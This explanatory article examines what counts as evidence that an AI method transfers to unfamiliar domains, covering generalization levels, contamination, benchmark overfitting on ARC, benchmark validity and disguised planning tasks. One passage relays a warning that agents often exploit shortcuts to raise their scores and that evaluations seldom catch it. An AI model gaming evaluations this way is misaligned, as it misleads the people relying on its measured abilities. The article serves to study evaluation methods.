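# What counts as evidence that an AI method transfers to unfamiliar domains

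## What does it mean for an AI method to transfer to an unfamiliar domain?

In artificial intelligence (AI), transfer means success in a domain, roughly a kind of task, that played no part in the design, tuning or training of whatever is being tested. Developers claim transfer when they say, for example, "our method works in chemistry, games and mathematics". They might mean that an AI picks conditions for chemical reactions, wins board games and proves theorems. Whether these successes count as transfer depends on what "our method" refers to and what the developers did between one domain and the next.

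The sentence could be about a model, meaning a trained network with a particular set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), in which case the same weights are used for the chemistry, the games and the proofs. It could also be about a learning procedure, where the same algorithm trains a separate network for each domain and none of the networks can do another's task. Or it could be about a whole system, meaning everything that produced the result: the model, its tools and settings, any human help, and the harness (the software around a model that sets its instructions, tools, memory and handling of long histories). "Method" is the loosest of these terms. It can mean any procedure credited with the result, such as a learning algorithm, a way of searching through possible answers or a way of organising several agents (programs in which a model acts step by step towards a goal).

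Two papers from 2026 show how different these claims are. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, compared learning procedures by teaching one small language model the same 64 programming problems in several ways and measuring how far the learning generalized in each case. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested a harness based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its experiments changed the harness's prompt, with no further training, and ran each version unchanged in several environments. A good result for either claim does not settle the other. A learning algorithm can work in three subjects even though the network it produced for chemistry cannot play any games.

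### Basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, such as 500 chemistry questions and an answer key. A domain is a family of tasks that are alike in what the system observes, what it can do and what counts as success. Chess openings and chess endgames belong to the same domain, but planning a chemical synthesis belongs to a different one. Several benchmarks can therefore test the same domain, so a method that scores well on many benchmarks may have been tested in fewer domains than it seems.

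Machine-learning researchers often use "domain" more narrowly. The survey *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) calls a domain new when part of the relation between input and output changes, as when a network must recognise familiar objects in cartoons instead of photographs. It classes a new set of possible answers as a new task, and a new kind of input data as a new modality. A paper that reports "domain generalization" in this sense may show transfer across a much smaller gap than the one between chemistry and games.

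A simple harness, such as one that gives a model a notepad and calls it again after every move, can have a very large effect on the model's score. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of small video games that come without instructions. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with a handcrafted one; in another game it scored 0.0% either way. *LIBERO-Agent* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, points out that a benchmark can also supply some of the capability it is supposed to measure, by providing ready-made perception and control tools.

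A held-out task is one that the organisers keep from both the developers and the system until the test. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones for scoring. Contamination is the presence of test tasks, or close copies of them, in a model's training data, for example when the data includes last year's chemistry exam and its answers. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so they look for indirect signs of contamination. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on its earlier puzzles, which reach a model as grids of digits. The prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour code, yet the model's reasoning treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as the benchmark does. This is good evidence of heavy exposure to puzzles of this type, but it does not establish that any private test puzzle had leaked.

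The last term is the freeze, the date after which no part of the method may change. A team could archive its code, prompts and weights on 1 March and then test them on mathematics problems that other people write in April.

### Chollet's levels of generalization

Much of the current vocabulary comes from François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which distinguishes degrees of generalization by how much new situations differ from earlier ones. Local generalization covers new examples of a known task after practice on many similar ones, as when a network trained on thousands of photographs of cats and dogs sorts new ones. Broad generalization covers a wide category of related tasks without further human help, including situations the system's makers could not foresee. One of Chollet's examples is a household robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalization,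 for which Chollet's example is the human mind, covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

The claim about chemistry, games and mathematics requires only local generalization if the developers trained a separate network on ample data for each subject, even though it sounds like the extreme kind. The standard test in machine learning also measures local generalization. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes this test as drawing its examples from the same fixed distribution as the training data. For generative AI, the paper recommends testing "novelty-based generalization" instead, meaning success on problems that did not appear in the system's training or development.

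Chollet also distinguishes kinds of generalization by who finds the situation new. In system-centric generalization, the situation is new to the system, while in developer-aware generalization it is new to the system's developers as well. The stricter standard exists because developers can put their own knowledge of a test into the system. For example, a chess program may play well in a position it has never met because a strong player wrote rules for positions of that sort, in which case the intelligence it shows is partly the programmer's.

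Calling an environment "unseen" can mean rather little, because an environment that is new to one agent may be thoroughly familiar to the system as a whole. *MemCo* (2026) studies agents that pool their experience of household tasks in a shared memory. It calls an environment unseen if the agent being evaluated gathered no experience there, even though other agents may have done so and passed their experience on through the memory. This definition is sensible for a study of collaboration, and the paper includes a separate test on room layouts held out from training.

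It is hard to verify that a large language model meets even the weaker standard. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) defines generalization as success on tasks that differ qualitatively from prior experience, and notes that the training data are typically unknown. An observer often cannot tell whether a model succeeded through a general ability, recall of similar examples, or a shortcut that happens to work on the test.

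Chollet also gives a reason to discount raw skill, which is that experimenters can get a system to almost any level of skill at a chosen task by building in enough prior knowledge or giving it enough practice. In the extreme case, a table that lists the right move for every possible position in a game would play perfectly and generalize to nothing. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. Roughly, a system earns more credit when a task demands more generalization, and less when more prior knowledge and experience went into the result. Suppose two programs reach the same strength at a new game, one after fifty practice games and the other after fifty million games and a manual of good openings. The first has given far better evidence that it could learn the next game too.

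Discounting a result for the prior knowledge behind it has limits. Someone who only wants good reaction conditions has no reason to care how much prior knowledge the developers used to find them, and nobody has an agreed way to add up the prior knowledge inside a large trained model. But some estimate of that knowledge is hard to avoid when judging a claim about transfer, because the claim is a prediction about domains where nobody has yet done the work of supplying it.

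### Near and far transfer

Psychologists were debating transfer long before computers existed. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued in 1901 that improving one mental function need not improve similar ones. Charles Judd replied in 1908 that every experience has the potential to generalize. Reviewers in the 1990s were still divided over much the same question.

Researchers usually distinguish near transfer, to a situation much like the one in which learning took place, from far transfer, to one that differs substantially. *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits*, a study of how students learn, gives a change of test format as an example of near transfer. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed the long stalemate in transfer research on comparisons of "apples and oranges", since studies under the same label had varied quite different things.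 They proposed nine dimensions for classifying transfer. Three describe the content, or what transfers: the skill itself (a fixed routine or a general principle), the change in performance (more speed, more accuracy or a better approach), and the demands on memory (whether learners must notice that the old skill applies or only carry it out when told to). The other six describe how much the context differs in knowledge domain, physical setting, time, purpose, social setting and modality.

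Barnett and Ceci concluded that looking for a single number for the size of far transfer is a mistake, and the same is true for AI. Moving from chemistry to mathematics is a large change in knowledge domain, but if both tests consist of written questions with short answers, the purpose and modality have not changed.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is an example of how near and far transfer can differ. For each of 64 programming contest problems, they built or chose four more, each further from the original than the last. The first is the same problem, but the solution must be in C++ instead of Python. The second puts a new story around the same underlying problem, the third is a different problem from the same family of algorithms, and the fourth is a recent contest problem with no deliberate connection to the original. The researchers used Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open-weight model,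 and compared training methods at points where each solved about 70% of the original problems, to avoid rewarding memorisation. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Way of learning | Same problem in C++ | New story | Same family | Unrelated problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24 | 29 | 24 | 22 |
| Imitating reference solutions | 44 | 29 | 18 | 20 |
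| Reinforcement learning (reward for correct programs) | 63 | 43 | 32 | 34 |
| Matching solved example in the prompt | 57 | 63 | 17 | 10 |

Imitation helped when the programming language changed but no longer helped once the story changed. Reinforcement learning kept some of its gain even on the most distant problems. The solved example gave the highest score on problems with new stories, but the experimenters had picked the right example for each problem. With a random example, the score on those problems fell to 21%, below that of the untouched model. In Barnett and Ceci's terms, picking the example removed the demand on memory, because the model never had to find out which earlier solution was relevant. Even the "unrelated" problems are contest programming, so all four columns lie within one domain, and the experiment cannot show how any of these ways of learning would fare in another,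 such as chemistry.

How soon a method benefits from earlier learning also matters. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) compared people and AI models on causal problems. In a new environment, people used the structure they had learned earlier starting with their first solution, while the models benefited only after some direct interaction with the environment, or not at all. A test that allows plenty of practice and reports only the final score would not show that difference.

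### Rival explanations

Suppose a method's scores in chemistry, games and mathematics are all high and correctly reported. The method may have transferred, but the mathematics score could also be due to contamination, meaning that the training data included the test problems or near copies with the numbers changed.

Redesign by people is harder to spot because it seldom appears in a table of results. It means changing the method, prompts, tools or scoring to suit one domain. If the chemistry version has a database of known reactions and the games version has a simulator that tries out moves, much of what transferred between the domains was the developers' skill. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, counts choosing a prompt template as a form of tuning, on a par with choosing a learning rate, and writes of such practices that "the human has been moved, not removed".

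Bespoke retraining changes a model's weights using data or rewards chosen for one domain. It is compatible with a claim that a fixed learning procedure transfers, but not with a claim that fixed weights do. It can also raise a benchmark score even if no questions have leaked. The ARC Prize Foundation describes a process in which a model generates tasks that resemble the benchmark's and solves them, the solutions are checked automatically, and the model is trained on the resulting reasoning. The process can be repeated to cover millions of tasks. The result is domain-specific overfitting, in which a system scores well on a benchmark's general type of task without improving elsewhere. The foundation believes this happened to its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or by design. Its published evidence is mainly the colour code in Gemini's reasoning, which is consistent with that explanation,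 but Gemini could also have learned the code from ordinary web data.

Selective reporting can also make a method appear to transfer. If a method has a one-in-three chance of looking good in any given field, a team that tries it in nine fields can expect about three successes, which is enough to produce our example. Readers can't correct for the other six fields if they never hear of them.

When tasks in different subjects share a format, one skill can look like several. Perhaps the chemistry, games and mathematics tasks all required writing a short program that an automatic scorer then graded. The successes would be real, but the subjects would differ mostly in vocabulary, and by the definition above they might count as a single domain.

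Finally, the scoring may be faulty. An agent can win a game through a bug, or satisfy a formula for "good reaction" with a mixture that would fail in the laboratory. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) relays a warning from the developers of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a standardised testing project, that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their scores and evaluations seldom detect it. The results in the three subjects may also have different explanations. Leaked problems could account for the mathematics, a purpose-built tool for the chemistry and a bug for the games, so a check that rules out such an explanation for one result would not rule out the others.

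## Why is a high score on fixed benchmarks not enough?

A benchmark score measures how well a system did on existing tasks. A claim of transfer is a prediction about other tasks, so it needs an assumption about what the old and new tasks have in common. Several different assumptions can usually fit the same scores, even when no test data have leaked and the developers have reported every result.

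### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this problem its best-known form in 1955. Every emerald examined so far is green, which seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented the word "grue" to challenge this. An emerald is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, the first one dug up after that date will be blue. Nobody expects this, and the past observations alone are not enough to explain why.

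Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies the riddle to AI under the name "projectibility", which concerns whether a step from observed to unobserved cases is warranted. Suppose a model does well on a legal test that supplies the relevant texts with each question. The model may be able to reason about law, or it may only be able to answer questions about a legal text in front of it, or to recognise patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit the test result, but they imply different performance when a lawyer asks the model to find the current law, compare sources and write a memo with citations. Another thousand questions of the same kind might not show which description is right.

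The claim about chemistry and mathematics has the same weakness. If both tests consist of short, self-contained questions, general reasoning and familiarity with the question format explain the scores equally well. But only general reasoning gives a reason to expect a good answer when a chemist hands the system a laboratory's untidy records and asks which experiment to run next.

Goodman's own solution was that people rightly prefer descriptions with a long record of successful predictions, such as "green", to those without one, such as "grue". "Good at reasoning" also has a fairly long record when applied to people, which may be why exam results seem so informative. Its record for AI systems is much shorter, and the assumptions behind human exams may not hold for them. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI evaluation, notes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien"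 Intelligences)* that AI systems can memorise and use shortcuts in ways that tests for people were not designed to handle.

Reynolds asks evaluators to state exactly which cases they are predicting and on what grounds, so that others can test the prediction. This is a more modest demand than solving the riddle. On this view, whether a benchmark is projectible depends on the cases being predicted. The same legal score may be good evidence about further questions from the same template but poor evidence about a lawyer's daily work.

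Sellers of legal-research software advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (confident false statements) because the tools drew on trusted legal databases. Reynolds cites a later evaluation by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for products from two major vendors. The sellers had argued from the design of their tools, but like people who argue from benchmark scores, they had offered no observations of the finished product doing the job.

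### Why more domains may not help

Testing a system in more domains rules out some explanations for its success, but not all of them. If a system also proves theorems, for example, its success cannot be due entirely to knowing chemistry. However, Reynolds points out that success in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning is still consistent with several narrower hypotheses. The system may need a familiar interface, or tasks that overlap with its training data. It may do well only when the problem is short, when all the information is given at the start, or when there are no tools or users involved. If all four tests share one of these features, a fifth test that also shares it will not show whether the system depends on it. To find out, an evaluator has to change that feature or sample the tasks that the claim is about.

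Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, shows that success across many domains can be weak evidence of general ability. As Mitchell recounts, Hans tapped a hoof to answer questions about arithmetic, clocks, playing cards and the composers of music. An official study in 1904 judged the abilities genuine, and Hans could perform even when the trainer was absent. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions rather than the subject, and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the questioner's face was out of sight. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping, which worked equally well in every subject.

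Mitchell and Martha Lewis tried a similar control on language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had matched or beaten people at puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Lewis rewrote the puzzles with a reordered alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters, and told the solver the new order. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did much worse. Those models are old, and the result may not hold for current ones. The design is still useful because it separates the ability to see an analogy from familiarity with the ordinary alphabet.

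### A review of 445 benchmarks

Benchmark designers could make such inferences easier by defining what they measure and choosing tasks that represent it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often they do so. It focuses on construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is supposed to measure.

The team began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them further to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these papers, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed language-model benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each. Two people reviewed a random sample of 46 papers and agreed moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so small differences between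 the percentages mean little.

Most papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% offered some evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The findings about tasks matter most for transfer. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain request. About 43% took at least some of their data from existing benchmarks, so a method's successes on two benchmarks may not be independent evidence.

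About 12% of the benchmarks drew all their items from datasets that happened to be available, and such items can have peculiarities that nobody intended to test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest whose problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable because calculators are forbidden. A model's score on AIME would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

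Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. But they note that models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination. They also say developers need to be clearer when they extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

The review has limits as evidence against benchmarks. It leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and its coverage ends before many recent tests of agents appeared. It also counts good and bad practices rather than wrong conclusions. A badly documented benchmark may measure the right thing by luck, although its readers could not tell.

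### Overfitting to a type of task

Leaked test items are still a problem for fixed benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined base models, which have had general training but not the later training that turns them into assistants. Across 20 benchmarks, some of these models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving the leaked examples no credit substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking.

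Keeping test items private prevents this kind of leak, but developers can still prepare a model for the general type of task. The two earlier ARC benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, illustrate the problem because their designers tried hard to prevent memorisation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and official scores come from unpublished puzzles.

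A developer can get round these precautions with the loop the ARC Prize Foundation describes, in which a model generates puzzles and trains on its own checked solutions. After millions of puzzles, the training data is likely to include one very similar to a given private puzzle, even though neither the model nor the developer has seen the private puzzle itself. The model then has much less to work out during the test. This works only if the private puzzles resemble the public ones. They did, because the designers made both sets in the same way so that the public set would be fair practice.

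NVIDIA's team openly used part of this approach in the foundation's 2025 competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team won with 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles after making heavy use of artificially generated data. The team also used test-time training, in which a system updates its weights on the test problem itself, so the score does not show how much the generated data contributed.

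The evidence that large commercial models have overfit to ARC is indirect. It is mainly that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code unprompted. The code is arbitrary, so the model must have been exposed to ARC material before, but that could have been the public puzzles, which have been online since 2019. Chollet and colleagues believe this kind of overfitting helps models on both benchmarks, but say they cannot measure how much it raised the scores.

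Other researchers have looked for signs that models reach the right grid without inferring the intended rule. Mitchell's group asked OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models to solve simpler ARC-style puzzles and state the rule for each. When the models produced the correct grid, they also stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. *PotARCin* (2026) added five related checks to ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, including defining the rule and inverting it. GPT-5.4, on a low reasoning setting, produced the right grid 84% of the time but passed all five checks on 47% of the puzzles.

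That gap is less serious than it looks. GPT-5.4 passed each check between 74% and 85% of the time. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed all five checks on only 34% of the puzzles. It did better than that, so its successes tended to fall on the same puzzles, as we would expect if it understood some rules thoroughly and others hardly at all. Neither experiment shows whether the shallower successes came from practice on generated puzzles.

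The ARC Prize Foundation has concluded that a benchmark's private tasks should differ in kind from any public examples. ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of video games that come without instructions, is an attempt to do this.

### The case for a general factor

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which one might not expect if every high score came from separate preparation. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models they have in common. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI uses this pattern to combine 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which gives each model a capability and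 each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale and fits both to the observed scores.

Factor analysis, a technique from intelligence research, gives similar results. It identifies a small number of hidden quantities that could account for the correlations between tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found a dominant factor in July 2026 results for the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Both studies took their data from the same leaderboard, so they are not independent confirmations.

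Zhu also tested how well a model's average score on eleven benchmarks predicted its score on a twelfth. When the twelfth was one of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work, the average accounted for about 77% of the variation in scores. This substantial success is hard to reconcile with the idea that each score reflects only preparation for that benchmark. But the task was easier than predicting results in an unfamiliar domain, because the statistical procedure could learn from other models' scores on the twelfth benchmark, and the eleven included the other three benchmarks of professional or agentic work.

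Part of the correlation may arise because newer models tend to beat older ones at everything. Zhu's main factor was closely associated with release date. Adjusting for release date reduced the factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from about 75% to 60%, although the uncertainty range included no reduction. The adjustment also removes real progress, so it cannot show how much of the factor is spurious.

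Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all. Someone outside the companies would see much the same scores in both worlds, but only the deep world gives a reason to expect success in a domain where no developer has done any work.

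The essay finds a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker pattern. Anthropic's Claude models were better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than their general level suggested, which fits what the company was thought to prioritise. The pattern was only borderline statistically significant. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the main component's share of the variation on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% after reasoning models arrived. These figures come from groups of eight and four models, far too few to establish a change. The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies work on predicting results from task demands, attributes disagreements over the number of factors mainly to the changing population of models.

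Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, offer more direct support for the "familiar formats" hypothesis. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that "reasoning" benchmarks agreed with "knowledge" benchmarks about as well as with one another. They also compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests. Whether two of these ranked models alike was better predicted by whether they shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by another model, than by whether they measured the same concept. A general ability could still exist alongside this effect of format, but agreement between benchmarks partly reflects similarities in how they pose and score questions.

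The Epoch AI essay suggests that a decisive test would be an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual. If models' scores on it followed their general level, that would strongly support the deep explanation. But outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot easily tell what would be unusual for a model.

### The ImageNet replication

An older experiment also counts in favour of fixed benchmarks. By 2019, researchers had spent nearly a decade improving image classifiers on the same two collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even if nobody trains on the test pictures, researchers who keep whichever techniques score best may gradually fit their methods to one test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets. They followed the original procedures closely, taking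 pictures from the same sources and giving labellers the same instructions.

Accuracy on the new tests was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 lower for ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If later models' lead had come from the particular pictures in the old tests, much of it should have disappeared on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attribute the fall to slightly harder pictures. When they kept only the easiest candidates for the new ImageNet test, they recovered the original scores almost exactly.

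The result is good evidence that years of competition on one benchmark can produce real progress, but it doesn't show whether that progress transfers to an unfamiliar domain, because the new pictures had the same origin and categories as the old ones. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a later study that covered a somewhat larger gap. The study took six learning algorithms known for improving results on ImageNet, trained them on a different collection called ImageNot, and found similar gains. This is evidence that improvements in learning algorithms can carry over to a new collection when the models are retrained on it, but the study covered only image classification.

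The evidence from language models is more mixed. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded benchmark questions and found that model rankings stayed largely the same, although the rewording exposed weaknesses in how well the models generalize. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that the ranking changed when leaked examples were excluded. A language model's training data may include the test questions, whereas ImageNet classifiers learned from a known set of images.

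Most users also need more than a stable ranking. The top ImageNet model in the replication fell from 83% to 72% accuracy on new pictures of the same kinds of object. It was still among the best available, but anyone relying on the original figure would have seen about 60% more errors than expected.

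## How can unfamiliarity be measured?

Evaluators can rarely compare a task with everything in a model's training data, so they have to estimate its unfamiliarity in other ways. They can disguise a known task, compare the programs that solve two tasks, build variants at increasing distance from a training example, or rate what each task demands. These methods are sensitive to different kinds of change, and a task may be new in only one respect.

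### Surface, content and structure

Blocksworld is a standard puzzle in automated planning research. A robot hand moves blocks one at a time to build a tower. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom. The shortest plan has six steps: lift C off A, put C on the table, pick up B, place it on C, pick up A, and place it on B.

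A surface change alters names, colours or language but not the problem itself. For example, we could call the blocks "wug", "dax" and "fep" and replace "pick up" with "zorble". The same six steps would still work, and a classical planner (a program that searches systematically through possible sequences of actions) would find them just as easily.

A content change introduces new facts. Suppose A, B and C are labeled carbon, iron and gold, and the goal is a tower with the heaviest element at the bottom and the lightest on top. The six steps are still correct, but the solver must know something about atomic weights to see why.

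A structural change affects what the solver can do, what it is trying to achieve, or how it learns about its progress. If a new action lets the solver swap any two blocks, it can finish in four steps: pick up B, place it on C, swap A with B, then swap B with C. The puzzle changes more deeply, and a memorised six-step plan is of little use, if the solver has to discover the goal by trying out arrangements, or if it cannot see the blocks and learns only at the end whether it succeeded.

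Changes to names, facts and available actions can overlap. "Nothing may rest on gold" is a new fact, but it also removes some of the solver's actions. The distinction still helps in judging claims of transfer. Chemistry and board games differ in all three respects, so a test that changes only the names covers a small part of the difference between them.

### Disguising a known task

Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with its vocabulary replaced. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested language models on 600 small problems in both forms. The best ordinary language model on plain Blocksworld, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of those problems, but no ordinary model reached 5% on the Mystery versions. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), solved 97.8% of the plain problems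 and 52.8% of the Mystery versions.

o1-preview might have seen that disguise in training, so the team made a new one from random strings, and the score fell to 37.3%. The drop may be a sign of contamination, but the team also changed the format of the problem description, which could account for some of it. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar gap for the same model on Logistics, a planning domain about deliveries, where it scored 94% on plain problems and 52% on freshly disguised ones.

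Newer models lose much less. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, updated 2026) uses 360 newly generated problems in eight domains from a planning competition. Some have hundreds of blocks. The disguised version replaces every name with a random string. The table shows how many problems each solver got right.

| Solver | Plain names | Random names |
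|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a prize-winning classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is strong evidence that it can plan without help from familiar words. It is weaker evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar problems, because replacing the words doesn't change a problem's structure. In its written reasoning, the model regularly identified four of the eight domains despite the random names. For example, it recognised Sokoban from the pattern of pushing boxes around a grid. A problem written in random strings may therefore be familiar to a model that has read many planning problems, even if it looks very strange to a person.

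Recognising the domain does not seem to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. By Corrêa and colleagues' figures, the model went from 104 solved problems to 97 on the four domains it recognised, and from 141 to 134 on the four it never named. If its success had depended on recalling the domain, its score should have fallen more on the second four. It may, however, have recognised some domains without naming them.

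Two experiments count against treating the fall in score as a measure of how unfamiliar the disguise is. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) replaced a growing share of the action and relation names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless tokens. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 27 problems with the original names, 19 with half of them replaced and 16 with all of them replaced. The length of each problem's shortest plan did not change, so the fall is due to vocabulary alone, although 40 problems are too few to estimate its size precisely.

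Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, compared different ways of disguising the names in planning problems. DeepSeek-R1 solved 89% of Blocksworld problems with the normal names and 56% with random English words. Success dropped to 33% with names chosen by a small model trained to make planners fail. All three versions have the same structure, and the two disguises replace the same words, so the further drop came from the choice of names.

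DeepSeek-R1 could usually work out what the confusing names meant when Obadinma and Zhu asked it to. On a grid navigation task, it planned well once it had its own translation. A translation helped older models much less. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems when Valmeekam and colleagues included one in the prompt. A low score on a disguised task can therefore come from trouble using confusing names while planning, even if the model understands the names or can plan.

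### Tool-using agents under all three kinds of change

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested surface, content and structural changes on agents that answer questions by calling software tools. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 6,050 questions about places in Beijing and gave it 12 tools, such as one that finds a place's coordinates from its name and another that calculates a ticket price. They replaced the names and phone numbers in the database with random ones so that the model had to use the tools instead of its memory. One version learned by imitating correct sequences of tool calls, and another by reinforcement learning.

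The researchers then altered the tools. For a surface change, they gave the tools meaningless names such as "Tool_a2fb". For a content change, they kept a tool's name but rewrote its description, so that a price calculator charged a tenth of the full price instead of half. For a structural change, they reversed the order in which the tools depended on one another. If the agent had learned to call tool A to get the input for tool B, it now had to call B first. The documentation described each change correctly.

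The table covers the hardest test of each of three types. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy compared with the unaltered tools. The last column is for a model that was also trained on altered examples.

| Change | Imitation training | Imitation plus altered examples |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar tool name has a new meaning | −50 | −4 |
| A tool's reply tells the agent to use a different tool | −45 | −5 |
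| The tools depend on one another in reverse order | −28 | −10 |

The agent trained with reinforcement learning handled changed names and redirections better than the imitation-trained agent, but the accuracy of both fell steeply when the order was reversed. Both often acted as if the old order still applied. In another test, a necessary tool had failed and had no substitute, so the correct response was to decline to answer. The imitation-trained agent declined 0.2% of the time, and 99.6% of the time after training on altered examples.

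The size of the loss is again a poor guide to distance. Giving an old name a new meaning lowered the imitation-trained agent's performance more than reversing the tools' order did, even though reversing the order seems the deeper change. The three kinds of change also interact. When Lv and colleagues added only examples with reworded tool names and descriptions, the loss from reversed order shrank from 28 points to 11. Perhaps the model had learned to use the descriptions, which helps whatever has changed.

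The scores in the last column need the same caution as those from models that practised on generated ARC puzzles. The researchers generated the altered examples without using the test's variations, so nothing leaked from the test, but the agent's score is weaker evidence of how it would handle other types of change. The experiment used one small model and an artificial set of tools, so the effects may differ in size elsewhere.

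### Comparing the lengths of programs

The ARC Prize Foundation wanted each game in ARC-AGI-3 to differ from existing video games and from the benchmark's other games. In practice, the designers consider two games too alike if a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two independent solutions joined end to end. The reasoning resembles file compression, in which two similar files take up less space together than apart because the shared material is stored only once.

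Suppose one game has a 200-line solution and another has a 220-line solution. Joined together, they have 420 lines, so the limit is half that, 210. If a 190-line program solves both games, it is 55% shorter than the joined solutions, and the pair fails the test. If the shortest possible program for both games has 340 lines, it is only 19% shorter, and the pair passes.

This test is attractive because it does not rely on anyone's impression of what looks new. A sceptic can challenge a pass by writing a shorter program. But the 50% threshold is very lenient. Any program that solves both games also solves each one separately, so if the separate solutions are already as short as possible, the combined program must be at least as long as the longer of the two, which is at least half of their total length.

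For example, suppose one game needs a 100-line program and a second needs 300 lines because it includes everything in the first and adds more. A 300-line program solves both games and is only 25% shorter than the 400 lines of the joined solutions, so the games pass, even though anyone who has mastered the second game has nothing to learn from the first. With the shortest possible programs, a pair can fail only if both games need the same number of lines and one program of that length solves both.

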